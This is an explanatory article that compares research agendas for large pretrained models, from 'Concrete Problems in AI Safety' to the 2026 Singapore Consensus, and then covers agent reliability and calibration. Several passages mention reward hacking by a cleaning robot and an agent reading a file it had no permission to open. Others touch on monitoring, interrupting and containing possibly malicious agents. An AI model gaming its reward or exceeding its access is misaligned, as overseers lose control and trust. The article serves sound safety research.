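# Research Agendas for the Reliability, Security and Governance of Large Pretrained Models

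## Large pretrained models and why research agendas are written for them

A large pretrained model is a neural network that a developer trains once, on a very large and general body of data, and that many people then adapt to different tasks. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators run on such models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "foundation model", because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as the base for other things. Chinese researchers often write "big model", and European Union law uses "general-purpose AI model". Many research agendas for these models have appeared since 2021, listing unsolved problems and proposing research on them. The case for these agendas rests on how people make the models and, even more, on how they reuse them.

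### From training data to a hospital assistant

Developers first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, filter it and remove duplicates. They then pretrain a neural network on this material by having it practise a task that needs no human labelling, such as predicting a hidden word in a sentence. After wrong guesses, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations try.

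Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset to change or specialise what the model does. The data may be human judgements of which answers are better, mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, or worked examples from one field, such as radiology. Fine-tuning takes much less computing power than pretraining, so outsiders can do it too.

The developer can then keep the weights private and let customers query the model through an interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. If somebody finds a defect in a model offered only through an interface, the developer can replace it for every customer, whereas nobody can recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

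Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that reads patient notes, answers clinicians' questions and suggests drug doses. Its software supplier will start with a pretrained model rather than train one from scratch. It will perhaps fine-tune the model on clinical text, then add standing instructions, a searchable store of the hospital's guidelines, input and output filters, and a link to the prescribing software. The result is a downstream system. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), stress that different organisations control these parts and that each can usually see only its own. The supplier may know very little about the training data, and the model's developer may not know that a particular ward depends on the model.

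### The argument from shared defects

The argument that these models need an agenda of their own has four premises:

1. Many downstream systems share a small number of pretrained models.
2. A downstream system inherits the defects of its model.
3. One defect can therefore make many systems fail together.
4. The people downstream are badly placed to find the defect themselves.

If all four hold, somebody should study the models directly, and not only the applications one at a time.

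Hardly anyone disputes that many applications rely on the same few models. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2021 that developers adapted almost all leading language systems from a handful of models, and Bengio and colleagues describe the same pattern across healthcare, finance and education. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified reliance on a few model and infrastructure providers as a possible source of systemic risk.

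The evidence suggests that adapted models often, but not always, inherit flaws from the pretrained model. Bommasani and colleagues made the stronger claim that "any flaws in the model are blindly inherited by all adapted models", and Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Roadmap for Big Model*, called this inheritance a hidden danger. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases tended to survive fine-tuning even when the new data did not contain them. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (2024) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which fine-tuned models inherited the pretrained models' weaknesses to attack with a probability of about 50%.

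The most direct way to test whether a model's defects come from pretraining or fine-tuning is to swap fine-tuning datasets between models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and their fine-tuning datasets. They trained all four combinations three times each, with different random seeds, and scored the results on 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number mentioned in the question. Each score compared the answers to a neutral prompt with the answers to a prompt containing the biasing element. The models with similar biases were mostly those that shared a pretrained parent rather than a fine-tuning dataset, which suggests that the biases came mainly from pretraining. Still, these are small models, and anchoring is mild compared with the defects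 that would worry a hospital.

Other results point the opposite way. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed and colleagues, 2022) found that biases in the fine-tuning data explained discriminatory behaviour better than the pretrained model did, although pretraining made simple corrections to those data ineffective. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) found that fine-tuned models can inherit bias from pretrained ones, but that fairly minor changes to the fine-tuning data can correct it, often with negligible loss of performance.

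The findings conflict less than they seem to. That kind of correction requires someone to have identified the bias first. A supplier who does not know that a model handles notes about elderly patients badly has no reason to curate data to fix the problem. So the premise should probably be that a defect tends to pass down unless someone downstream knows about it and acts. Fine-tuning also adds defects. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined how task-specific fine-tuning degrades the safety training of small open-weight models, which other organisations may then reuse without repeating that training.

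*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable on Hugging Face, a public repository. Only 136 of them (0.8%) were recorded as the base for other models, 419 in total, while 1,239 web applications on the site referred to at least one flagged model. The low share is a reason to doubt that defects spread through the whole ecosystem, but it only slightly weakens the argument, which concerns the few models that everyone builds on.

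*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses the safety engineering term "common mode failures" for cases where systems fail in the same way at the same time. The usual protection is a second, different component that backs up or checks the first, which works only if the two fail independently. If the hospital's dose suggestions come from one fine-tuned copy of a model and its safety filter is another copy, a flaw in the parent model may disable both.

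Buying models from two vendors may protect against errors less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings were random and independent. Some of that gap is legitimate because competent judges should reject the same unsuitable people, so the simulation is clearer evidence of correlated decisions than of correlated mistakes.

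*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the theory of monoculture to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still lower overall welfare. Peng and Garg later showed that sharing a rule can help applicants find viable matches, but makes outcomes more variable for those at high risk. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little research on predicting or mitigating such single points of failure.

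The fourth premise is that customers have no specification to check a pretrained model against, because its behaviour emerges from the training data and no engineer writes it down. Bommasani and colleagues thought the real risk was that people were building a great many things on models that nobody could yet characterise.

### The objection that harm depends on the application

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against treating safety as a property of the model, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their best example is the phishing email, an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is on the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer who wanted a model to refuse to write phishing emails would have to make it refuse to write emails at all. The same problem arises in our hospital, because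 the lethal dose of a drug is routine information for a toxicologist but dangerous in other hands, and the text of the question may not reveal who is asking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* records another complaint from critics, that constraints on models hinder useful applications and prevent little harm.

Traditional engineering gives the objection some weight. McDermid and colleagues describe attempts to analyse a car component apart from its use and report that this is difficult even for an electric motor, because the hazards depend on whether a designer fits one per wheel or one per axle. Bommasani and colleagues conceded at the outset that it is easier to reason about a specific system with specific users.

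But Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse. They say the argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and adversarial inputs, and they allow exceptions even within misuse, such as sexual abuse imagery of children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, sensibly argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. McDermid and colleagues give the stronger answer. When a supplier derives a clinical tool from a general model, the analysis of hazards on the ward needs facts about how that model fails, and work on the model can provide them. The objection therefore rules out any plan to certify a model as safe once and for all, but it does not refute the argument from shared defects.

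It also leaves a gap between tests of the model and tests of the finished product. Neumann and Singh imagine a workplace support chatbot to which an employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves messages about late nights, another classifies the case as a crisis, and a third drafts a crisis response. The employee's moment of stress ends in a formal report, even though each component may have worked as intended. Tests of the model alone would miss this, and tests of the finished chatbot would show the outcome but not how it happened.

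### One wrong dose, six concepts

If the hospital assistant occasionally recommends ten times the correct dose when given clear notes and routine questions, it has a reliability problem. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should in ordinary use.

Robustness is how well the system keeps working when its inputs change. A new ward might use abbreviations that were rare in the training data, or someone might deliberately word a question to cause an error. Security is protection against people who want to steal, corrupt or take over the system. The wrong dose would be a security failure if an outsider had planted false advice in the training data or hidden an instruction for the assistant in a referral letter. Robustness and security overlap whenever there is an attacker.

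Safety is about whether a system causes harm. The tenfold dose harms nobody if a pharmacist catches it. An assistant can also work exactly as intended and still be unsafe, if its designers intended it to answer questions that it should pass to a doctor.

Accountability concerns who must explain the error and to whom. Governance covers the rules and institutions that determine whether the hospital may use the assistant, what evidence the supplier must produce first, and who checks that evidence.

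### Kinds of agenda document

A literature survey organizes published research, and its list of open problems reflects its authors' reading, whereas a roadmap proposes a course of work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence produced *A Roadmap for Big Model*, which covers topics from data and computing systems to applications such as protein research. Most of its chapters end with future directions.

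A consensus report is negotiated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) started from a synthesis of existing reports. More than 100 participants from 13 countries commented over several rounds, and the report kept the points of broad agreement. That gives it authority, though the procedure probably also favours sentences general enough for everyone to accept. An expert survey puts the same questions to many people separately and counts the answers. It preserves disagreement, but it measures opinion, and the result depends on who replied. Real documents mix these forms. The 2021 Stanford report, for example, is a survey that also argues for a programme.

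### When is a listed problem concrete?

Whatever the form, an agenda can name a worry without giving anyone something to do about it. Four questions help to tell the difference:

1. Does the statement define the failure so that two people would agree it had occurred?
2. Does a measure of it exist?
3. Does any method improve that measure?
4. Is there a level that counts as enough, and someone bound to meet it?

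Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they could not characterise whether the foundation was trustworthy, and called this a critical problem for researchers, providers, application developers, policymakers and society at large. The statement was fair at the time, but it is vague. Two inspectors could examine the hospital's model for a month and disagree about whether it was "trustworthy". Without a defined failure, there is nothing to measure or improve, and because the problem is addressed to everyone, no particular group is obliged to solve it.

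Kim and colleagues studied how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Anyone with an answer key can settle whether this happened, and the agreement rate measures it. Choosing models from different companies is a weak answer to the third question, since in their regression on the 71 models a shared company added only about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate. Accuracy mattered far more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often, so the problem seems to get worse as models become more capable. As for the fourth question, the study sets no acceptable rate, and measuring the rate doesn't oblige anyone to keep it within a limit.

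Older safety-critical industries have answers to that last question. McDermid and colleagues compare targets of at most one unsafe failure per million operations or hours with AI tests in which attacks on a model's safeguards succeed tens of percent of the time. Sometimes the science exists and the obstacles lie elsewhere. Casper and Mindermann judge the methods for addressing child sexual abuse material to be comparatively mature, and see the obstacles as standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can remove. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

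## The main agendas and what each one lists

Amodei, Olah and four colleagues (2016) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* five years before the Stanford report. It described five problems that they thought people could start experimenting on straight away. Later agendas have many more authors and cover a much wider range of topics. Over time, the typical entry has changed from a question for researchers into a task for companies and governments.

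### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and five colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley chose the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" themselves and reviewed earlier research on each. The paper covers accidents, meaning cases where a designer has a task in mind but the resulting system does unexpected harm. Public discussion of accidents had concentrated on superintelligent machines. Amodei and colleagues thought this encouraged imprecise speculation, so they used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their example instead.

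"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) groups five problems by where things go wrong, using a cleaning robot as the example. The first two arise when the designer chooses the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning fast may knock over a vase (a negative side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision (reward hacking). The third arises when the designer knows the right objective but can't check it often. The robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object (scalable oversight). The last two arise in learning, even when the objective is right. A robot that experiments may put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and a robot trained in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

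"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers several ways to limit a robot's side effects. One is to penalise the robot for changing things, in proportion to d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the present state of the environment, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀. But this robot would resist all change, including changes that people make. A better penalty compares the future under the robot's plan with the future in which the robot does nothing, so that it isn't penalised for changes that would have happened anyway. This doesn't work well if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing means dropping it. A third idea is to penalise "empowerment", a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can either press it or not.

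So a reader gets a candidate formula, the reason it fails and something to try next. Amodei and colleagues could meet this high standard partly because they covered only five problems. They left privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy to others, though they said they strongly supported such work. They wrote with models trained on labelled examples and agents trained by reward in mind. Large pretrained language models became the norm only about three years later.

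Two of the six, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, wrote another agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini. The four again relied on their own judgement, but by then they had seen large models, and this time they included threats from attackers. Their headings are robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (detecting them), alignment (making a model pursue what people intend) and systemic safety, which includes using machine learning to defend computer networks. Fairness and privacy have no separate heading. Each problem comes with a motivation and suggested research directions.

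### A university surveys everything

The Stanford report appeared a month earlier, in August 2021, and was much larger. Bommasani and colleagues, more than 100 people, all at Stanford, worked in groups to write its 26 chapters. Six chapters cover what the models can do, three cover applications in healthcare, law and education, eleven cover technology, and six cover society.

The six concepts from the hospital example are spread across this plan. Security shares a chapter with privacy, safety shares one with alignment, and distribution shift has its own. These all come under technology, while misuse and legality come under society. No chapter has accountability or governance in its title. This arrangement suits a specialist looking for the state of one subfield. It is less useful to somebody who has to decide whether a product may go on sale, because the relevant chapters are in different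 parts and have different authors.

In their introduction, Bommasani and colleagues called for warning labels on research models that were unfit for deployment, and for much more rigorous testing and auditing of models that affect people's lives. An inspector can check whether a model has a label, but the introduction does not specify which tests would show that a model is unfit or who would have to attach the label.

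### The Beijing academy's roadmap

Yuan and colleagues posted the first version of their roadmap on 26 March 2022. It also had more than 100 authors, but they came from several universities and from companies such as Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance. They divided the field into 16 topics, grouped under resources, models, key technologies and applications. One chapter covers reliability and security, and the next covers governance.

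The chapter on reliability and security surveys attacks that plant bad material in training data, and the defences against them. Yuan and colleagues then explain why big models may be more exposed than small ones: their training data are too large for people to inspect, and an attacker's hidden behaviour can pass into products built on them. They complain that the earlier work is split between AI researchers and information security researchers, and they ask for one framework. The chapter ends with five directions:

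- giving models explicit domain knowledge and mechanisms for symbolic reasoning
- designing systems to be reliable from the start, and testing them in simulation
- resisting and detecting adversarial attacks, which alter a model's input or its training data to cause errors
- training on confidential data without exposing them
- letting models go on learning as their surroundings change

Some of these proposals are more concrete than others. For simulation, Yuan and colleagues specify three jobs: find the disturbances that make a system fail, find the most likely failures, and estimate their probability. A test engineer could start on these, at least for a system whose failures are easy to recognise. The call for symbolic reasoning is a bet on one way of building models, and the chapter offers no way to measure whether it has worked.

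Six of the paper's authors wrote the governance chapter. They define governance broadly, as evaluating, guiding and supervising a model at every stage from data collection to practical use, while promoting innovation. They give it six objectives: "AI for good", security, interpretability, fairness, robustness and accountability. Security here mostly concerns data, including the state's authority to keep data in the country and control transfers abroad. This meaning is wider and more political than the one our hospital's supplier would have in mind.

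The open problems follow the same objectives and vary in quality. On accountability, the six say that principles need technical backing, such as measures of whether training data are reliable and representative, and developing these is a research task. On the governance system as a whole, they ask stakeholders to agree on values, divide up the work and cooperate. This request is too vague for anyone to clearly fail at it, as was the 2021 appeal to "society at large".

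### Copied passages and a withdrawal

On 8 April 2022 Nicholas Carlini, then at Google Brain, published *A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research* (Carlini, 2022), which presented evidence that the roadmap contained text copied from at least a dozen papers. One of them was a paper by Carlini and others about removing duplicated text from training data. A co-author of that paper had found some of the text oddly familiar while reading the roadmap.

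Carlini then ran the deduplication project's tools on the roadmap itself. The search checked almost every paper accepted at the leading machine learning conferences for runs of at least ten words that appeared in the roadmap and in exactly one earlier paper. Requiring exactly one match excluded stock phrases, such as copyright notices, that appear in many papers. Carlini checked the worst cases by hand and left out any where the two papers shared an author. There may have been more copying than the search found, since the collection did not include unpublished preprints.

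Some of the copying was careless enough to change the meaning. Carlini's group had written "we show" when reporting that over 1% of the text most models emit is memorised training data. The roadmap kept "we show", as if its own authors had done the measuring, and dropped the percent sign, so the sentence read "over 1 of the data".

One passage on Carlini's list is in the fairness section of the governance chapter. It explains that removing bias from individual words can still leave a model biased at the sentence level, and it describes a remedy that replaces sensitive words with others.

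The academy responded within a week. It issued a statement dated 13 April and apologised on Twitter the next day, according to *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA. The academy said it had asked the authors for a "rigorous review" of the article, that an outside panel of experts would investigate, and that it would hold those responsible to account. On 20 April Sha Yuan, the first author, withdrew the paper from the preprint server arXiv.

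By then Carlini was worried about the reaction, because some readers had called for dismissals and bans from arXiv. In a note added on 12 April, Carlini asked people not to turn the case into a witch hunt. The note also included a figure missing from the first version, that roughly 1% of published, accepted papers contain a higher proportion of copied text than the roadmap did. With 100 authors, the copying could have happened in many ways. Junior authors may have thought that a citation gave them permission to copy, or students may have cut corners under pressure to deliver. Senior authors may have read the text and found it reasonable without knowing where it came from. Carlini still stood by the criticism, on the view that a survey is valuable for how it reframes a field, and that one with copied descriptions gives readers little more than a list of references would.

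The roadmap's lists of future directions are probably still decent evidence of what researchers at leading Chinese institutions regarded as unsolved in spring 2022, because the examples that Carlini printed all describe earlier research. Some of the ideas in those lists are second-hand, though, such as the three robustness problems that Yuan and colleagues openly take from another survey. The original papers are a better source than the roadmap for how a method works.

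### Two lists of questions from 2024

By 2024 chatbots were in wide use and the agendas had become more specialised. Anwar, Saparov and about 40 colleagues wrote *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which mostly leaves out image models and robots. They named 18 challenges, including the lack of governance, and sorted them into three groups. Seven concern scientific understanding, six concern methods for building and deploying the models, and five are sociotechnical, meaning they depend on people and institutions as well as code.

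Each challenge describes a problem, such as confounded and biased evaluations of language models, and is followed by research questions. There are more than 200 questions in total. This format suits a doctoral student, who can spend a year on one question. It is less useful to a ministry or a company with a fixed budget, because the questions are not ranked by priority. Answering a question also does not necessarily make any model safer, since people can understand exactly why a test is biased and still use it.

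Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues took the one challenge about governance, more or less, and gave it a whole agenda in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). Technical AI governance means technical work that lets people make and enforce rules about AI. The group organised the problems around six capacities that a governing body needs:

- assessment, or finding out what a system does
- access, which outside examiners need before they can assess anything
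- verification, or checking that a developer's claims are true
- security
- operationalisation, or turning a principle into a procedure or standard
- ecosystem monitoring, or keeping track of how AI is developing and spreading

They combined most of these with each of four things to govern: data, computing power, models and deployment. Combining verification with computing power, for instance, raises the problem of how a developer could prove how much computation a training run used without giving away trade secrets.

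Of the agendas so far, this one bears most directly on the fourth question from the previous section, whether anyone is required to meet a sufficient level. Reuel and colleagues list problems concerning the tools needed to check compliance with any rule. They leave it to others to choose the level and decide which rules are desirable.

### Agendas that came out of meetings

The Singapore Consensus also covers only technical research, but it came out of a conference. The first edition followed a meeting in April 2025. The second, from July 2026, followed one on 18 and 19 May 2026. Its 14-member steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and people from government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea.

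The 2025 edition divides the field into three areas by when the work takes place. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification. Control means monitoring a system after deployment and intervening when necessary. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience, which covers tracking how AI is spreading, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure and institutions for AI agents.

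The contributors added this area because the number of incidents is growing, which they think shows that prevention alone is insufficient. That inference is reasonable, but the new area also shifts some of the work to organizations that use the models. For example, a hospital would have to prepare for its assistant to fail because of a defect that the hospital did not cause and probably could not have found.

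The scope is general-purpose AI, which rules out self-driving cars, and AI policy research is also excluded. The policy exclusion is loose in practice, since the 2026 edition opens with a note that sorts the research by policy area, such as cyber misuse or child safety, and often returns to agreed risk thresholds and shared incident reporting. Unusually, the contributors highlight "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing results, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety information while competing for orders.

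Most priorities in the main report are short descriptions of things that should exist, such as harder evaluations of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. More than 100 people can agree that evaluations should be harder, but a tester can't work out from that description how hard is enough.

A companion report on AI agents, systems that plan and act over many steps with little supervision, comes nearer to something one could require. It has ten principles, in three stages:

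- **Design and development:** least privilege (an agent gets only the access it needs), traceable identity and auditability.
- **Testing and deployment:** validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability.
- **Operation and monitoring:** runtime assurance (checks while the agent is working), interruptibility, legibility (people can follow what it is doing) and human oversight.

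For each principle, the companion report describes current company practices and the governance context in places including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. The contributors admit that some of the ten principles are much better established in practice than others. Tools for managing many agents at once are still largely a research topic.

*AI Security Priorities* also came out of a meeting, but a small one, and the organisers asked for scores where the Singapore process had looked for agreement. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, wrote for readers with limited money and staff. There are twelve of them, mostly from the research organisation RAND and from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. They proceeded as follows:

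1. They invited 30 experts to preliminary interviews. Five took part, and the interviews informed a list of 60 possible projects.
2. Fourteen people attended a workshop, seven of them from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas, and each of them rated the projects for importance.
3. Seven further experts estimated how much effort each project would take.
4. Two researchers searched for existing work on each project.
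5. The team combined the results into one ranking by importance and another by cost-effectiveness, and drew 18 priority areas from the top of the two.

Specialists then wrote up each area, drawing on their own knowledge as well as the workshop. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that the useful items that need few resources are mostly shared foundations such as assessment protocols, while the most important items tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research.

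Gekker and colleagues define AI security as the intersection of AI and cybersecurity, including protecting model weights, using AI to defend networks, and containing agents that may be malicious. They describe attacks on a model's inputs and training data as the field's early phase, which is roughly what the Beijing academy's chapter covered in 2022. Their four themes are strategy and policy, coordination between companies and government, security engineering, and the governance of agents. They do not cover fairness or reliability in ordinary use, so they offer little help with, for example, a hospital assistant that gives wrong doses when no attacker is involved.

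Each entry is an instruction, such as "Develop a tamper-proof secure weight module", followed by a statement of the problem, some projects and the conditions for success. For example, a project on AI systems that attack the computers hosting them needs both machine learning researchers and security practitioners, because a team that lacks either will produce threat models that are too abstract or too narrow.

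Some of the people making these recommendations could profit from them. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular sells audits and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and that the agenda recommends more of both. Two authors co-founded Irregular and hold equity in it. Another co-founded a start-up that makes monitoring tools for agents, and the chapter on agents recommends that kind of oversight. RAND gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for signs of influence.

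The invited experts gave the scores, and they ranked national deterrence, which Irregular does not sell, first for importance. Both facts make it less likely that Irregular's commercial interests shaped the results. But Irregular staff helped to design the interviews and the workshop, and people recruited through professional networks may share the organisers' outlook. The small size of the panels is probably the bigger problem, because with 14 raters at most, replacing a few of them could have changed which projects made the list.

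### The agendas side by side

| Agenda | Who made it, and how | How it divides the field | What it leaves out | Form of its problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues | Six researchers, own selection | Wrong objective; objective too costly to check; faults in learning | Privacy, security, fairness, economics, policy | Questions with candidate methods and experiments |
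| *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani and colleagues | More than 100 authors at Stanford, chapter by chapter | Capabilities, applications, technology, society | No chapter on accountability or governance as such | Surveys with open questions |
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues | Four researchers, own selection | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | No heading for fairness or privacy | Motivation, then research directions |
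| *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022, withdrawn), Yuan and colleagues | More than 100 authors, chapter by chapter | Resources, models, key technologies, applications | Little on who must do the work | Surveys with future directions |
| *Foundational Challenges* (2024), Anwar and colleagues | About 40 authors | Scientific understanding, methods, sociotechnical challenges | Mostly limited to language models | 18 challenges, over 200 questions |
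| *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Reuel and colleagues | Some 30 authors | Six capacities, four things to govern | Which rules to adopt | Open problems arranged in a grid |
| Singapore Consensus (2025 and July 2026) | Conferences and rounds of comment; over 100 contributors from 13 countries in 2026 | Risk assessment, development, control; from 2026 also societal resilience | AI policy research, narrow systems | Priorities; ten principles for agents |
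| *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker and colleagues | Interviews, a scored workshop, expert authors | Policy, coordination, engineering, agents | Ordinary reliability, fairness | 18 instructions with projects |

Some of the agendas in the table share authors. Stephen Casper co-wrote both 2024 agendas and was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Bengio had a part in all three. Ben Bucknall, the second author of the technical governance agenda, also contributed to the Singapore document. When the same problem appears in several agendas, part of the agreement may come from the same people repeating themselves, so a funder should not count it as several independent endorsements. The overlap also helps, because these people know which earlier questions led to no progress.

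### One problem, reworded over ten years

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, our hospital might try its assistant on the adult wards, be satisfied with the results, and then use it in the children's ward, where safe doses depend heavily on body weight.

Amodei and colleagues asked in 2016 how to ensure that a robot "recognizes, and behaves robustly, when in an environment different from its training environment". An assistant used with patients, for example, should detect when they are unlike the ones it learned from, and it should still work well. They worried most about silent errors, where a system goes wrong and gives no sign of it. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues separated the two demands, putting detection under monitoring and coping under robustness. This makes sense because an alarm that alerts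 a pharmacist can be useful even if the model copes badly.

In the governance chapter of 2022, Yuan and colleagues kept mainly the second half. They equated robustness with generalising to untested data, and asked which kinds of shift a model can learn to handle. They also noted that most existing methods need training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, labelled by environment, but modern datasets merge many sources and lose the labels. This framing makes the children's ward example a problem in learning theory. The neighbouring chapter treats much the same failure as a reason for models to learn continually, but doesn't connect the two discussions.

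The 2026 Singapore Consensus instead points to persistent gaps between what benchmarks, or standard tests, suggest agents can do and what agents do reliably in practice. This comparison leaves out training data, probably because of how developers build models today. When the training data include a large part of the internet, hardly anyone outside the developer can say whether paediatric notes were among them, but a hospital can at least find out whether the tests covered children.

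Gekker and colleagues depart furthest from the original. Their risk management framework for agents calls for mechanisms to "detect and limit out-of-distribution behavior", so that agents do not generalise beyond tested environments and tasks. This brings back detection but drops the hope that the system will cope with unfamiliar conditions. On this wording, the assistant would stay switched off in the children's ward until somebody had tested it there.

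A hospital could write this rule into a contract, which it could hardly do with the 2016 or 2022 versions. However, the rule forbids using a model on cases that nobody thought to test, and people buy general-purpose models largely to handle such cases. The framework also does not say how to draw the boundary of the validated context. For example, a small, underweight seventeen-year-old on an adult ward may fall within that context if it is defined by ward, but not if it is defined by dose.

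## Reliability: correct behaviour in ordinary use

Even if a hospital uses its assistant only in tested conditions, it must still decide how often the assistant has to be right. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) explains why this is hard to apply to AI agents. The definition assumes that people agree on what counts as failure, that the mix of demands is known and that conditions are fixed. All three assumptions hold for an infusion pump. But an agent may find the right dose by opening a file it had no permission to read, and people can disagree about whether that is a failure. Agents also receive requests that no designer listed in advance, and the software and data around them keep changing.

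Capability is what a system can do at its best, and accuracy is how often it succeeds on average over a set of tasks. Neither shows whether the system will succeed again on a task it has already solved.

### The arithmetic of repeated success

Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps, gets each one right 95% of the time, and fails the job if it makes any mistake. If the mistakes are independent, it finishes 0.95²⁰ of its jobs, or about 36%. To finish 95% of them, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. The actual completion rate will be higher than this calculation predicts if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes, but lower if the 95% comes from tests of single steps, because in a real job a small early error can spoil later steps.

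An agent that solves a task 70% of the time has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.3⁵) of solving it at least once in five independent tries, but only a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of solving it all five times. The higher figure matters to someone who can recognise a good attempt and discard the rest, while staff on a ward who act on every answer need the lower one.

Agents with the same average accuracy can differ widely in how consistently they solve tasks. If pₜ is the probability that an agent solves task t, its accuracy is the average of pₜ, while its rate of solving tasks five times out of five is the average of pₜ⁵. An agent with 70% accuracy might have a 70% chance on every task, which gives a five-out-of-five rate of 17%. Or it might always solve 70% of the tasks and never solve the others, which gives a rate of 70%. All other agents with 70% accuracy fall between these two rates. The second agent is much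 easier to work with because its failures are predictable, so a hospital can find out which tasks it fails and avoid giving it those tasks.

Some current tests check whether a model succeeds every time it repeats a task. ShellBench, released in November 2026, has agents handle everyday tasks involving emails, calendars and bills, and runs each task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In a test on spreadsheets and reports, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). By the reasoning above, its accuracy on a single attempt must be between 62.5% and 91%.

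### Knowing when to doubt an answer

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration can help make a fallible model usable, much as hospitals can employ fallible junior doctors partly because the good ones know when to ask for help.

To measure calibration, testers record a confidence and an outcome for each task and sort the tasks into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin:

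ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, and N is the total. Say the assistant suggests 100 doses. It states 90% confidence for 60 of them and gets 45 right (75%), and it states 60% for the other 40 and gets 24 right (60%). The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated but still useless for finding errors. An assistant that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a pharmacist using it can't tell which doses to check. So testers also measure discrimination, which is how often a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and lower is better. The assistant that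 always states 70% scores 0.21. An equally accurate assistant that states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong scores about 0.03.

### When the patients change

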